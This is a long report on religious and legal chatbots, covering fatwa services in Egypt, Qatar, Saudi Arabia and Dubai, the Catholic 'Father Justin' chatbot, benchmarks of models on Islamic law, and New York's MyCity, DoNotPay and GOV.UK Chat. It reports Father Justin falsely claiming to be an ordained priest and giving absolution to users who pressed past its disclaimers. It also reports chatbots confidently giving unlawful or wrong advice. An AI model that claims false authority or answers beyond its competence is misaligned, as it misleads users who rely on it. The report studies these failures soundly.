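Some hard questions won't look like family questions. A man might ask how to atone for a broken oath without mentioning that the oath was "if you visit your sister again, you are divorced". Software could classify this as a question about oaths and tell him how many poor people to feed. The woman with diabetes who wants to know whether to fast tomorrow has a medical problem. Ayyad gave personal status and inheritance only as examples, so Hasin may refer her as well, but it would need some other rule to do so.

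### Why inheritance needs a person

Sending inheritance questions to a scholar may seem odd, since much of the work is arithmetic that ordinary code could do without a language model. When a man dies leaving a wife, a son and a daughter, his wife receives one eighth and the children share the rest, with the son receiving twice as much as the daughter. From an estate of 240,000 Egyptian pounds, the wife gets 30,000, the son 140,000 and the daughter 70,000.

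Establishing the facts is much harder than calculating the shares. Debts come out of the estate first, so if the man owed 48,000 pounds, the shares fall to 24,000, 112,000 and 56,000. A flat he handed to his son before he died may still belong to the estate. If he had divorced his wife and the waiting period had ended before his death, she would normally inherit nothing, and the children would get 160,000 and 80,000.

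So a wrong answer about a divorce spoken in anger could cause a dispute over an estate years later, when the only other witness to the quarrel is dead. It makes sense here for code to calculate the shares and for a mufti to establish who the heirs are and what there is to divide. The Missouri eligibility tool used fixed rules in a similar way, but there a person came in at the end rather than during fact-finding.

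### Manara and Virtual Ifta

Saudi Arabia introduced the Manara robot at the Grand Mosque in Mecca during Ramadan in 2025. According to iAfrica, the robot answers religious questions in several languages and can connect people who have complex questions with senior clerics by live video. The report doesn't explain who decides whether a question is complex, or give any figures on the robot's answers.

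A video link is a better form of referral than a queue because the scholar can ask about anything the visitor left out and get an answer immediately. Speed also matters in Mecca, where a pilgrim who has made a mistake in the rites may have only hours to correct it before travelling on. But a video call takes up a scholar's time just as a meeting does. If many visitors ask for one, the operators will be under pressure to let the robot handle more questions by itself.

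In October 2019, Dubai's government launched Virtual Ifta, a chatbot that answered only simple questions about prayer, in Arabic and English, according to *Cyber-Sheikh*, an article from the American think tank CSIS. This limit took the place of a referral rule, since anyone with another kind of question had to look for a mufti themselves. *Cyber-Sheikh* mentions no way for the chatbot to pass a question on.

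Officials claimed that the public had responded well and promised that the answers would become more accurate with use. Some scholars objected that a computer would never understand the context of a question or the person asking it, and one mufti said that "the end times are near". Pimentel reports in *Chat GPMufti* that the government dropped the service within two years as it turned to more commercial uses of AI. That decision reflects the government's priorities and is little evidence of whether the answers were right.

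| Service | Who decides on referral | Rule for referral | What its operators have reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatwa Chat, Qatar | Unclear: the software or the user | The issue is novel and complex | 99% user satisfaction, but no accuracy figure |
| Hasin, Egypt (still awaited on 26 November 2026) | The platform, although users can also ask for a documented reply | The case is personal and complicated, as in personal status and inheritance | The size of its archive |
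| Manara, Saudi Arabia | Unclear: the robot or the visitor | The question is complex | No figures in iAfrica's account |
| Virtual Ifta, Dubai (2019, since closed) | Nobody, as far as CSIS describes it | None, since it covered only simple questions about prayer | A positive public response |

### What the Egyptian rulings permit

Dar al-Ifta is building Hasin although it has ruled against relying on AI applications for fatwas. Under the ruling, AI is permissible in principle, and whether a particular use is lawful depends on its purpose. But Muslims may not rely on it for fatwas, because its answers may be wrong or contradict established rulings, and it has no sound method for deriving a ruling or judging the sources.

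Egypt's Fatwa Authority separately ruled that Muslims may not depend independently or entirely on applications such as ChatGPT to interpret the Quran, as MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reported in January. Under the ruling, they should turn to recognised commentaries and qualified scholars. The words "independently or entirely" seem to leave room for software that helps a reader find the right commentary.

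Some of Dar al-Ifta's objections would weaken if the technology improved. Its ruling on fatwas refers to "current applications", and a future system might cite its sources properly and apply a consistent method. But Dar al-Ifta also requires a mufti to be an upright Muslim who is accountable to God, and a program can't meet that requirement however accurate it becomes.

Whether Hasin fits the ruling depends on what kind of answers it gives. Ayyad says it isn't an independent source of fatwas and only helps people find what scholars have already decided. This distinction between information and advice is as hard to maintain here as it is in legal work. If the husband asks Hasin about anger and reads that a divorce doesn't count when a man has lost his reason, he may well take this as the answer to his own case. Mustafa Abdel-Karim, one of Dar al-Ifta's fatwa secretaries, also promoted the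 platform as a way to get a clear answer instead of waiting a day or two, which will appeal to the very people who ought to wait.

### Resolution 258 and the missing name

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation that rules on new questions in Islamic law, considered AI at a session in Doha in May 2025. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes AI permissible by default, on six conditions. AI must be lawful in its purpose, funding and results; bring benefit and prevent harm; not insult religions; protect information, rights and freedoms; and not threaten security. Its users must be honest and transparent and document their work properly.

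The resolution doesn't mention fatwas, so it neither approves nor forbids a service like Fatwa Chat. Its condition on documentation and transparency would probably affect such a service most. One could reasonably read that condition as requiring the service to tell people that software chose their answer and to keep a record of which fatwa it used.

It also leaves open who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. The Academy recommends studying whether to grant AI legal personality, meaning rights and duties of its own, like those of a company. A later ruling in favour could leave the person harmed worse off, because an operator might then try to blame a machine that has no money or conscience.

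The Egyptian rulings leave a similar gap. Under them, the mufti is responsible for a fatwa, and the public should not rely on a machine for one. Ayyad writes that AI "does not bear the responsibility of a mufti", and he calls on religious institutions to develop ways to verify and supervise what it produces. But he doesn't say who is answerable when somebody relies on the machine anyway.

Mahmoud al-Tahhan, another fatwa secretary, has offered a partial solution. According to Sada El-Balad's *الطحان*, Hasin will answer only from stamped and signed fatwas in Dar al-Ifta's registers, so users can find out who issued them. This protects people against invented rulings. But suppose Hasin shows the husband a fatwa from 1974. The mufti who signed it took responsibility for another man's case, and nobody has signed the decision that it also fits the husband. At Garfield, a client in this position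 would at least have a named solicitor and an insurer.

Officials say the archive holds more than 10 million approved and documented fatwas from over 130 years of work, an average of around 210 a day. The total may include short answers given by telephone or online in recent years. If so, a mufti may not have worked through all of them with the same care, and Dar al-Ifta should tell users which kind of answer they are reading.

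### The case for a hybrid system

Several scholars favour combining software with muftis. In *Fatwā and AI*, a review of earlier research, Ahmed (2024) recommends that software handle large volumes of questions while the mufti judges what suits each situation. Ab Razak, Nasrul and Abbas (2026) give the most detailed proposal, for Malaysian pilgrims, in *Towards a Sharīʿah-Compliant Framework for AI-Supported Fatwa in Malaysian Hajj Management*.

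The pilgrimage suits their case well. Pilgrims make the same mistakes every year, such as performing rites in the wrong order, and a mistake can invalidate a rite or require a compensatory sacrifice. Malaysian scholars have spent decades writing resolutions on these problems. A pilgrim who makes one of these mistakes needs the existing answer quickly and in her own language, and has little use for new reasoning.

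Under the proposal, the software would retrieve answers from an authenticated collection and show each answer's source and that source's authority. Authority matters in Malaysia because each state issues its own fatwas. A state fatwa can bind people within that state once the state's ruler has consented and the government has published it, while national resolutions are only advisory unless a state adopts them. If the software's confidence in an answer was too low, it would refer the question to an accredited mufti instead of answering. The institution would log mistakes and audit the results.

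The best argument for letting an AI service answer easy questions and refer hard ones to a mufti is that, without it, a pilgrim who can't reach a scholar will ask a friend in the next tent or a general chatbot. Neither will tell her which authority the answer comes from or refer doubtful questions to a mufti. People who need a mufti's full attention also wait longer if easy questions aren't automated and the mufti spends the day repeating settled answers.

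However, the argument depends on how many questions a service receives. Dar al-Ifta's FatwaPro app for Muslims abroad receives up to 15 questions a day on average, and over 60% of recent ones concerned family matters. At 20 minutes each, one mufti could answer all 15 in five hours, so a service of that size has little reason to let software answer any of them.

An alternative is to have a mufti review every answer before it goes out, which avoids having to decide which questions to refer. Ayman Abdel-Moamen, an information systems consultant at Al-Azhar, Egypt's leading Islamic institution, has proposed a platform that drafts a summary of opinions and evidence. A mufti would check the summary and classify the case before issuing the fatwa, according to Vetogate's *استشاري نظم المعلومات بالأزهر يقدم مشروع "الفتوى الذكية"*.

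It does change the order of the mufti's work, though, because the mufti would read a summary of the law on anger before learning how angry the husband was or that there was an earlier divorce. The software would do better to gather the facts first and hold back the summary until the mufti has pictured the case.

### When the old fatwa does not fit

The main objection to the hybrid proposals is that a fatwa is an answer to one person. Suppose two men send the same message about a divorce spoken in anger. One can't remember speaking, and his wife and brother say he was beside himself. The other is the husband in Cairo, who remembers everything. If the archive contains a fatwa telling a man like the first that his divorce didn't count, the software will match it to both messages, because the difference between the two men isn't in the text.

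Changes over time create the same difficulty. Dar al-Ifta cites the thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi, who held that applying a ruling based on custom after the custom has changed is contrary to the consensus of scholars. For example, a phrase that everybody in a town once understood as a divorce may now be only an insult. An archive that covers 130 years will contain rulings based on both old and current customs, so an accurately quoted ruling can still be the wrong answer if the custom behind it has changed. Ab Razak and colleagues accept that retrieval can produce outdated or inapplicable texts when the collection is poorly maintained.

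Supporters of a hybrid can fairly reply that scholars could record the facts on which each fatwa depended, such as "the man did not know what he was saying" and "no earlier divorces". The software would then ask each new questioner about those facts and refer the case if any answer differed. This is much better than matching on wording alone, and the software would refer the husband's case if he answered honestly.

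At five minutes each, labelling Qatar's 400,000 fatwas would take one full-time scholar about 33,000 hours, or roughly 20 years, and labelling Egypt's 10 million would take nearly 500 years. In practice, a service would label the few thousand fatwas that its software retrieves most often and show the rest only to muftis.

The proposal for Malaysian pilgrims is also untested, and Ab Razak and colleagues note that almost no studies measure retrieval quality or error rates in existing fatwa portals and apps. A service could start by testing its software on pairs of questions that differ in a single fact, such as whether the man remembers what he said, and leave that fact out of the opening message. Good software would ask for the fact or refer the question to a mufti. If it gives both men the same fatwa instead, it shouldn't be answering questions of that kind.

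## Religious chatbots that answered without a reviewer

Most of the fatwa services could pass a hard question to a mufti. Father Justin, a chatbot that an American Catholic organisation released in April 2024, answered every question itself and told people it was a priest.

### Father Justin

Catholic Answers, a non-profit in San Diego, explains and defends the Catholic faith on the radio and online. On 23 April 2024 it put an animated, bearded priest on its website to answer spoken questions, using a language model and its own library of articles. In its launch announcement, it said it wanted an "authoritative yet approachable" character and was confident nobody would mistake the AI for a human. It also said the app was no substitute for a priest.

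The character claimed to have been a priest for 25 years and to belong to the Diocese of Assisi in Italy, according to The Pillar's *I just have to take my lumps*, an interview with the organisation's chief operating officer, Jon Sorensen. Al-Sibai's *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers* reports that the character replied "I am as real as the faith we share" to a question about Israel and Palestine, which the software had apparently misheard.

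Most of the outcry was over confession. Catholics believe that only a priest can absolve sins in confession. When The Pillar's interviewer asked to confess, the chatbot heard the confession, set a penance and recited the words of absolution. Religion Unplugged's *What Happens When An AI Avatar Is Given A Priest’s Collar?* quotes an exchange in which the penance was to pray the Our Father three times. The chatbot also approved baptising a baby with Gatorade in an emergency, although Catholic baptism requires water.

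The chatbot was inconsistent about whether it had a priest's powers. For the OSV News report *AI ‘priest’ sparks more backlash than belief*, Christian asked whether it could forgive sins, and it claimed that authority "as a Catholic priest". When asked directly whether it could hear a confession and give absolution, it refused and recommended a local church. *Electric Priest*, in The Lamp, also reports that the chatbot disclaimed priestly powers in ordinary conversation but gave absolution to people who pressed harder. Someone who tested it only once could easily have concluded that the safeguard worked.

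Catholic Answers dropped the priest character by about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 24 April, the day after the launch announcement. A few hours later it brought the character back as plain "Justin", in a button-down shirt. In *Just “Justin” for Now* (Check, 2024), its president explained that the organisation had chosen a priest to convey knowledge and authority, and out of respect for the clergy, and had not expected anyone to ask a computer graphic for absolution.

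This happened even though thousands of people had tried the app over six months, as Sorensen said. *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha* (Christian, 2024) reports that the developers also tested it with questions from callers to the organisation's radio show. Those questions were a poor guide to what people would ask a priest, because callers know that the hosts are there to explain doctrine and would hardly ask one to absolve them on air.

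Check complained that some users were trying to trick the app, and said the logs showed that one of them had a substantial background in AI. That may excuse some of the stranger answers, but it is a weak excuse for the absolution, since hearing confessions is one of the main things a priest does.

### Wrong doctrine and false authority

A reviewer who knew the rules on baptism would catch the Gatorade answer, which would be wrong whoever gave it. The absolution was wrong because it came from a chatbot, but its wording was close to a priest's and the penance was ordinary, so a reviewer who compared the text with church teaching might find nothing to correct.

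| What the chatbot said | If a real priest said it | From the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| You can baptise a baby with Gatorade in an emergency | False | False |
| Christ gave the apostles the power to forgive sins, and priests inherit it | Church teaching | Church teaching |
| I absolve you of your sins | Effective, in a proper confession | No effect |
| I have been a priest for 25 years | Could be true | False |

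Sorensen said the team had probably written a lot of the false biography, because a well-developed character helps to stop the model from straying. The biography therefore doesn't seem to have been simply a hallucination. A measure meant to control the chatbot also gave it an office it didn't hold. Somebody needed to review the character before the launch, and checking the answers one by one would have been a poor substitute.

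No longer presenting the chatbot as a priest solved most of the problem. When Al-Sibai questioned "Justin" afterwards, it said it was an AI and had never been a priest. It also called itself a lay theologian who had "dedicated [its] life" to studying the faith, a more modest claim but still untrue.

A commenter on The Pillar's interview asked whether the team had broken canon 1379, the church law that penalises a person who attempts to give absolution without the power to do so. The canon probably doesn't apply, because it covers persons and no member of staff tried to absolve anybody. Sorensen publicly accepted responsibility for the experiment, which none of the fatwa services' operators have done for a machine's mistake.

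### Omar Amer's 30 questions

A chatbot's errors of doctrine are easier to measure than its false authority. For a master's thesis at the Franco-Arab University of Africa in Mali, Omar Amer asked models such as ChatGPT and Bard 30 questions about Islamic law and compared their answers with recognised sources. Google dropped the name Bard in early 2024, so the thesis covers old models. A summary in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo describes individual answers but gives no overall error rate.

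One question was whether Muslims may combine two of the five daily prayers when it rains. A model answered that combining is allowed only during travel or *hadana*, which means child custody and has nothing to do with prayer. The four main Sunni schools of law disagree about rain. The Shafi'i school allows people to combine the noon prayer with the afternoon prayer, and the sunset prayer with the night prayer. The Maliki and Hanbali schools allow only the second pair, and the Hanafi school normally allows neither. A correct answer would have given these positions or asked which school the person follows.

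A model also answered that a Muslim man may never marry a Jewish or Christian woman, and that such a wife would have no right to a dower (the husband's marriage payment to her) or to maintenance. The Quran permits Muslim men to marry chaste women from communities that received earlier scriptures, and the same verse requires the husband to pay the dower. Some jurists restrict these marriages further, so a cautious answer would be reasonable, but a husband who believed the model's answer might refuse his wife money he owed her.

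In another answer, the chatbot said that the *qunut*, an extra supplication in the dawn prayer, is a forbidden innovation that invalidates the prayer. Two of the four schools, the Maliki and Shafi'i, recommend it, and no school holds that it invalidates the prayer. If the chatbot were right, many followers of those two schools would be praying invalidly every morning.

The models did better on questions where the principle was settled. When asked about using AI to set interest rates, ChatGPT correctly answered that interest is forbidden whether a person or a machine sets the rate.

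### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Larger tests have used fixed question sets with reference answers. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on rulings from the four Sunni schools. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on classical legal texts, including Shia ones. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on seven fields of Islamic scholarship, including law.

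| Benchmark | Question set | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Atif and colleagues | 120 questions, each in two languages and for four schools (960 in all) | GPT-4o: 46% fully correct in English, 28% in Arabic |
| Elmahjub and colleagues | 718 items from 38 legal texts and seven schools | GPT-5: 68% correct |
| Gaben and colleagues | 3,465 items in Arabic from 35 works | Gemini 3 Pro: 0.89 out of 1 |

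Newer models have probably improved, but their progress looks larger in the table than it is because the tests differ. Two-thirds of Gaben and colleagues' items are multiple choice, and others supply the passage that contains the answer. Open questions with no passage are closest to what a person types into a chatbot. On these, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.80, GPT-5.1 scored 0.68 and the ten systems averaged 0.57. Atif and colleagues also marked strictly, since a correct answer with extra relevant detail could count as only partly correct. GPT-4o's answers were entirely wrong 17% of the time in English and 19% in Arabic.

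GPT-4o did worse in Arabic even though the researchers took the rulings from an Arabic encyclopedia. In English, it was fully correct on 56% of Hanafi questions but only 37% of Maliki ones, perhaps because more Hanafi material is available online. A Maliki user would have no way of knowing that the answers were less reliable.

The ten systems Gaben and colleagues tested averaged 0.84 when given the right passage. This supports using retrieval, although a real service has to find the passage itself. Two systems built for Islamic questions, Fanar-Sadiq and Islamic-RAG, each scored about 0.75 overall, below the two leading general-purpose systems, so a specialised system isn't necessarily more accurate.

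Three professors of Islamic studies also answered 148 of the questions and scored 0.75, against 0.90 for Gemini 3 Pro. The professors had to work without books and outside their own specialities, whereas a mufti can look things up. On the 42 open questions without a passage, the professors scored 0.75 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77.

Elmahjub and colleagues found that the models they tested often accepted a false assumption in a question, a weakness that matters more for the public. Six of the nine models did so on more than 40% of such questions, and the worst did so on 86%. One question asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa, founder of the Hanafi school, set for a sale with payment now and delivery later. Llama 4 Maverick supplied eight, although the source lists only six.

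The husband in Cairo could easily ask such a question: "Since anger cancels a divorce, do I need to do anything?" Giving the models worked examples made them slightly more likely to accept false assumptions, so better instructions may not fix the problem.

The benchmark is harsh in other ways. Some questions are about what a particular book says on a particular page, which few members of the public want to know. The best model's 21% hallucination rate includes every wrong answer, even when the model didn't invent a source.

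None of these scores measures how well a model draws out missing facts. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) has 3,200 multiple-choice questions on Islamic law and another 800 that test whether a model favours one school. These questions are useful for testing knowledge, but they include all the facts needed to answer them, whereas the husband left out his earlier divorce. Family law makes up 20% of the set, half the share of family problems among the Egyptian public's questions.

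### When a model declines to answer

Muslim jurists have a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. Atif and colleagues tested whether three of their models could admit not knowing, using 48 questions in each language. They told the models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and warned that a mistake would lead to jail.

Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to answer 90% of the questions in Arabic and got about 1% wrong. In English, with the same warning, it declined 20% and got 40% wrong. GPT-4o declined none of the English questions and got 45% wrong.

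In a referral service, Gemini would refer 900 of every 1,000 Arabic questions to a mufti, which is safe but saves little work. With 1,000 English questions, it would refer 200 and send out about 400 wrong answers.

Stricter warnings were no more dependable. Fanar, the Qatari model behind Fatwa Chat, declined 25% of the English questions after the basic warning but only 4% after a stricter one. The test used old versions of all three models and a small sample of 48 questions. Still, a service that relies on a model to decline questions beyond its ability should test this in every language it offers. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) provides a larger test set of 3,810 open-ended questions, so models can't score points by guessing among options.

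Gaben and colleagues had their models report a confidence score. On open questions without a passage, GPT-5.1's average confidence was about 25 points higher than the quality of its answers. If the proposed service for Malaysian pilgrims used such scores to decide which questions to refer, it would have to set its threshold by comparing the scores with the quality of real answers. Otherwise, it would refer almost no questions if the model nearly always reported high confidence.

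### Whether a machine may answer a personal question

Jewish and Catholic thinkers, like Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, object that knowing a rule is different from having the standing to decide somebody's case. This objection would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

The Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, tells people to find themselves a teacher. The Talmud says that scholars who memorise rulings and decide cases from them "destroy the world", because they don't know the reasons behind the rulings. Later rabbis disagreed about whether to rely on collected rulings. Joseph ibn Migash, in twelfth-century Spain, thought that a man who relied on the collected rulings of earlier authorities was safer than one who overestimated his ability to reason from the Talmud. Four centuries later, the Maharal of Prague preferred a judge who reasoned for himself and sometimes erred to one who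 copied rulings from a code. He compared the judge who copied to a blind man on a road.

Ibn Migash and the Maharal were writing about people who ruled from books, but their disagreement also applies well to software. A chatbot that quotes reliable rulings could be better than an overconfident amateur by Ibn Migash's reasoning, but by the Maharal's its answer isn't a proper ruling even when it is correct.

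Chatbots also face a practical difficulty, because the right answer can depend on the asker's finances. In some disputes about whether food is kosher, a rabbi may rely on a more lenient opinion if the stricter one would cause a serious financial loss. Two families can therefore ask the same question about a pot of meat and properly get different answers. A rabbi who knows them may already know what they can afford.

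Catholic teaching is stricter about sacraments than about advice. The Vatican has said there are no sacraments on the internet, so Father Justin could not have given a valid absolution even if a real priest had been typing the words. As for advice, Father Thomas Dailey, who holds a chair in social communications at a seminary in Pennsylvania, told Christian that language models can supply a lot of information, but that people still have to verify it and decide how to apply it.

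Questions of conscience depend heavily on that last step. In Catholic teaching, a sin is mortal only if the matter is grave and the person acted with full knowledge and deliberate consent. A chatbot can explain these conditions, but to work out whether she consented freely, a frightened 19-year-old may need a long conversation with someone who can tell when she is being too hard on herself.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, is also relevant to Father Justin, though it came nine months later. It states that only a human being can be a moral agent and that nobody should present an AI as a person.

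### People with no adviser within reach

The best reply to these objections is that many people will never get the long conversation. Sorensen said Catholic Answers takes about eight questions a day on the radio, while its website gets more than two million visits a month. It couldn't afford enough staff to answer everyone. In Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot*, Father Michael Baggot recalls taking his questions about the faith to the internet before he became a Catholic, and says what he found there was important to him.

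This is a good argument for chatbots that offer information. Someone curious about purgatory at midnight loses nothing by asking a chatbot first, provided the answer is accurate. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that plays a priest, because a simulated absolution gives an isolated person nothing. Software would serve that person better by relaying the church's teaching for their situation, which is that perfect contrition, together with a firm intention to confess as soon as possible, obtains forgiveness even of mortal sins.

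The Gatorade question is a harder case for those who want a person to check every answer. In an emergency anybody may baptise, and a parent with a dying newborn can't wait an hour for a reviewer. They need to be told correctly and immediately to use water and to say the baptismal words while pouring it. A priest could approve that instruction once, in advance, and ordinary code could show it whenever somebody asks about emergency baptism.

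### Accuracy and fake empathy

Salwa Alinat-Abed of the Open University of Israel plans to study how people experience such answers. Her project, *Between the Visible Text and the Hidden Intention*, is about Muslim fatwas in Israel's Arab society, although its full title includes the word "halakhic". She will use software to compare about 300 human and machine answers for tone, personal detail, citations and signs of responsibility, and will interview around 50 people who ask AI tools for religious guidance. The project description contains no results.

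One of her targets is "fake empathy", caring phrases with no sign of responsibility behind them. The interviews seem more promising than the text analysis for studying this, because a language model can write "I take responsibility for this answer" as easily as "I'm sorry for your loss", and a mufti's blunt two-line reply may come from someone who will answer the phone the next day. To show whether people prefer a warm wrong answer to a cold correct one, the comparison will also need scholars to judge whether the answers are right.

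### What would have prevented the failures

| Failure | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|
| Gatorade for baptism; *hadana* as a reason to combine prayers | Better sources, with fixed answers for emergencies |
| A wife's rights denied; another school's prayer declared invalid | Review before sending, by someone who knows all four schools |
| A question that depends on the person's health or history | Referral |
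| Absolution, and a claim to be an ordained priest | Not offering the service |

Sources alone would not have been enough, since Father Justin already drew on Catholic Answers' own library and still got baptism wrong. Magisterium AI, another Catholic chatbot, draws only on 27,000 church documents, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025). That restriction should help with doctrine, but it doesn't qualify the chatbot to act as a priest.

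A chatbot that refers users to a human also has to help them reach one. When Father Justin refused to hear a confession, it told Christian to find a local priest, then said it couldn't connect anyone to a church and suggested an online search. A list of parishes with phone numbers would have been easy to provide.

### Embarrassment and harm

Father Justin gave most of its notorious answers to journalists and other people who were testing it, and none of the accounts describes anyone who relied on its absolution or baptised a child with Gatorade. Amer asked his questions for research, and the benchmarks involved no real users. These cases therefore document errors, embarrassment and a risk of harm, but no actual harm.

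The lack of reported victims is weak evidence that there were none, because a believer who thought Father Justin had absolved them would have had no reason to complain. Catholic Answers was in a good position to find out, since it kept logs and required users to give an email address and a phone number. It could have searched the logs for the words of absolution and written to everyone who had received them. Neither Check's statement nor the interviews mention either step.

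Prothom Alo describes a much older case in which a wrong religious answer killed someone. During a journey in Muhammad's lifetime, a man with a head wound needed to wash before prayer and asked his companions whether he could use clean earth instead of water. They told him he couldn't, because he had water. He washed and died. Muhammad said they had killed him and demanded to know why they had not asked someone when they did not know the answer.

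The companions knew the usual rule, that clean earth is for people without water, but not the exception for someone whom washing would injure. One of Amer's questions, about fasting with diabetes, poses the same danger. A model answered that fasting is permissible if the person's health allows. That is true, but it leaves the diabetic to decide whether they are healthy enough, and a mufti who looked into the case might forbid the fast.

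## Public legal chatbots that answered without a lawyer

Several public legal chatbots, like Father Justin, have given people answers that nobody checked first. Wrong answers can also hurt people who never used the chatbot, such as a rental applicant when a landlord asks it whether he has to accept her.

### MyCity in New York

In October 2023 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced a chatbot for local business owners. It was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services, and ran on Microsoft's AI platform. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages, including guidance on how to avoid fines. Five months later, The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that some of the chatbot's answers would lead business owners to break the law.

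For example, the chatbot said that landlords did not have to accept low-income tenants who pay part of their rent with a federal voucher, known as Section 8. Landlords in New York City may not reject tenants for this, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot also said that employers could take their workers' tips, which is illegal, although employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage. It wrongly said that restaurants could refuse cash and that landlords could lock out their tenants.

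The chatbot didn't always give the same answer. One reporter got the right answer about vouchers, but ten of the publication's staff asked the same question and all got the wrong one, according to The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC* (2026), a republished version of the investigation. A landlord who checked the answer by asking again could easily have got the wrong one both times.

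Nobody knows whether anyone acted on these answers. The city's policy was to delete most of the chatbot's data within 30 days, which would have made it hard to find and warn the people who received the answers.

### The city's disclaimer

When the investigation came out, the chatbot's page described it as trained to provide official business information. A small note warned that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page also suggested checking answers against the links provided, but many answers had none.

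The city then strengthened the warning, describing the chatbot as a beta product and telling people not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) describes.

The warning also conflicted with the chatbot's purpose. The city had built it to tell business owners what the law required, and owners who can't rely on it for that have little reason to use it. The warning reached only the person asking. A restaurant owner who read it might have checked the rule on tips, but if he didn't, a waiter could have lost her tips without ever seeing the warning.

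Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions it would accept. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had suggested cutting the chatbot after reading the coverage. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first report.

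A lawyer could have prevented the best-known errors fairly cheaply. People often ask whether a landlord must accept housing vouchers or whether a boss may keep tips, and both questions have short, settled answers. The city could have had a lawyer approve those answers once, then used ordinary code to display them. A church could handle questions about emergency baptism in the same way.

### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

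DoNotPay, an American subscription service, made much bolder claims than New York did. It advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and offered to produce "perfectly valid legal documents" and to help customers sue anyone "at the press of a button". A quotation on its website, credited to the Los Angeles Times, compared it favourably with human lawyers. Andrew Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, noted in a statement on the case that the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosted for young people.

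In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, brought a complaint against DoNotPay. It alleged that the company had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer at writing documents and giving advice, and that it had not hired or retained any attorneys to test the quality and accuracy of its legal features.

DoNotPay settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. Under the order, the company had to pay $193,000 and tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

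Without the missing tests, DoNotPay had no good basis for calling its documents as good as a lawyer's, but the lack of tests doesn't prove the documents were bad. The remedy is narrow and mainly restricts advertising. As the FTC describes the order, DoNotPay doesn't need a lawyer to review each document. A company that made more modest claims could probably sell equally untested documents without facing a similar case.

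### GOV.UK Chat

The British government tested its chatbot much more thoroughly before offering it to the whole country. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government services, using Anthropic's Claude models and about 80,000 pages of official guidance. After two pilots with more than 10,000 users, the government added it to the GOV.UK app. The quiet release was on 26 March 2026 and the official launch on 14 May, according to *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on.

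No official reads GOV.UK Chat's answers before users do. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the technology department's public record of the tool, has a "human review" entry that mentions no human except the user, whom the government encourages to check the pages linked in the answer. The record dates from the 2025 pilot, but the national service still relies on users to check answers. A language model also screens each draft answer for tone, quality and any advice it might contain, and blocks drafts that fail.

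The chatbot declines questions that fall outside government guidance. In the pilot that DSIT describes, it also rejected any message containing a phone number, email address or card number, to protect personal data. If a tenant pasted in her landlord's whole letter, the chatbot could reject it because of the phone number at the top. It would explain why, but she would have to remove the number and try again.

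The chatbot can ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. The Government Digital Service, which built it, says it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. In March 2026 the chatbot couldn't transfer them to one, but the developers were working on it.

### From 76% to 90%

The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance. Many of the failed answers addressed only part of the question.

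This is a much better measure than Fatwa Chat's satisfaction rate, because the graders had a standard to compare the answers with. Only 64% of the app users who answered a survey were satisfied with GOV.UK Chat, so satisfaction can be lower than accuracy as well as higher. But the Government Digital Service doesn't break down the 90% accuracy figure into tax, benefits and visas, or say how many of the inaccurate answers could have cost somebody money.

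The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British group of tax specialists, found lower reliability when it tried some common tax questions. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of them:

| Question | The chatbot's answer | LITRG's view |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 of bank interest need to file a tax return? | Gave the £10,000 threshold and other reasons a return might be necessary | Comprehensive and useful |
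| Is there capital gains tax on a house given to a sister? | No | Wrong, because the law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value |
| Must someone with a £33,000 pension repay the winter fuel payment? | No | Potentially misleading, because it depends on total taxable income |

The winter fuel answer was right for someone with no other income. But the income limit is £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 of bank interest could have to repay. The chatbot later pointed to the relevant guidance, but a user who had already read "no" might not have read it.

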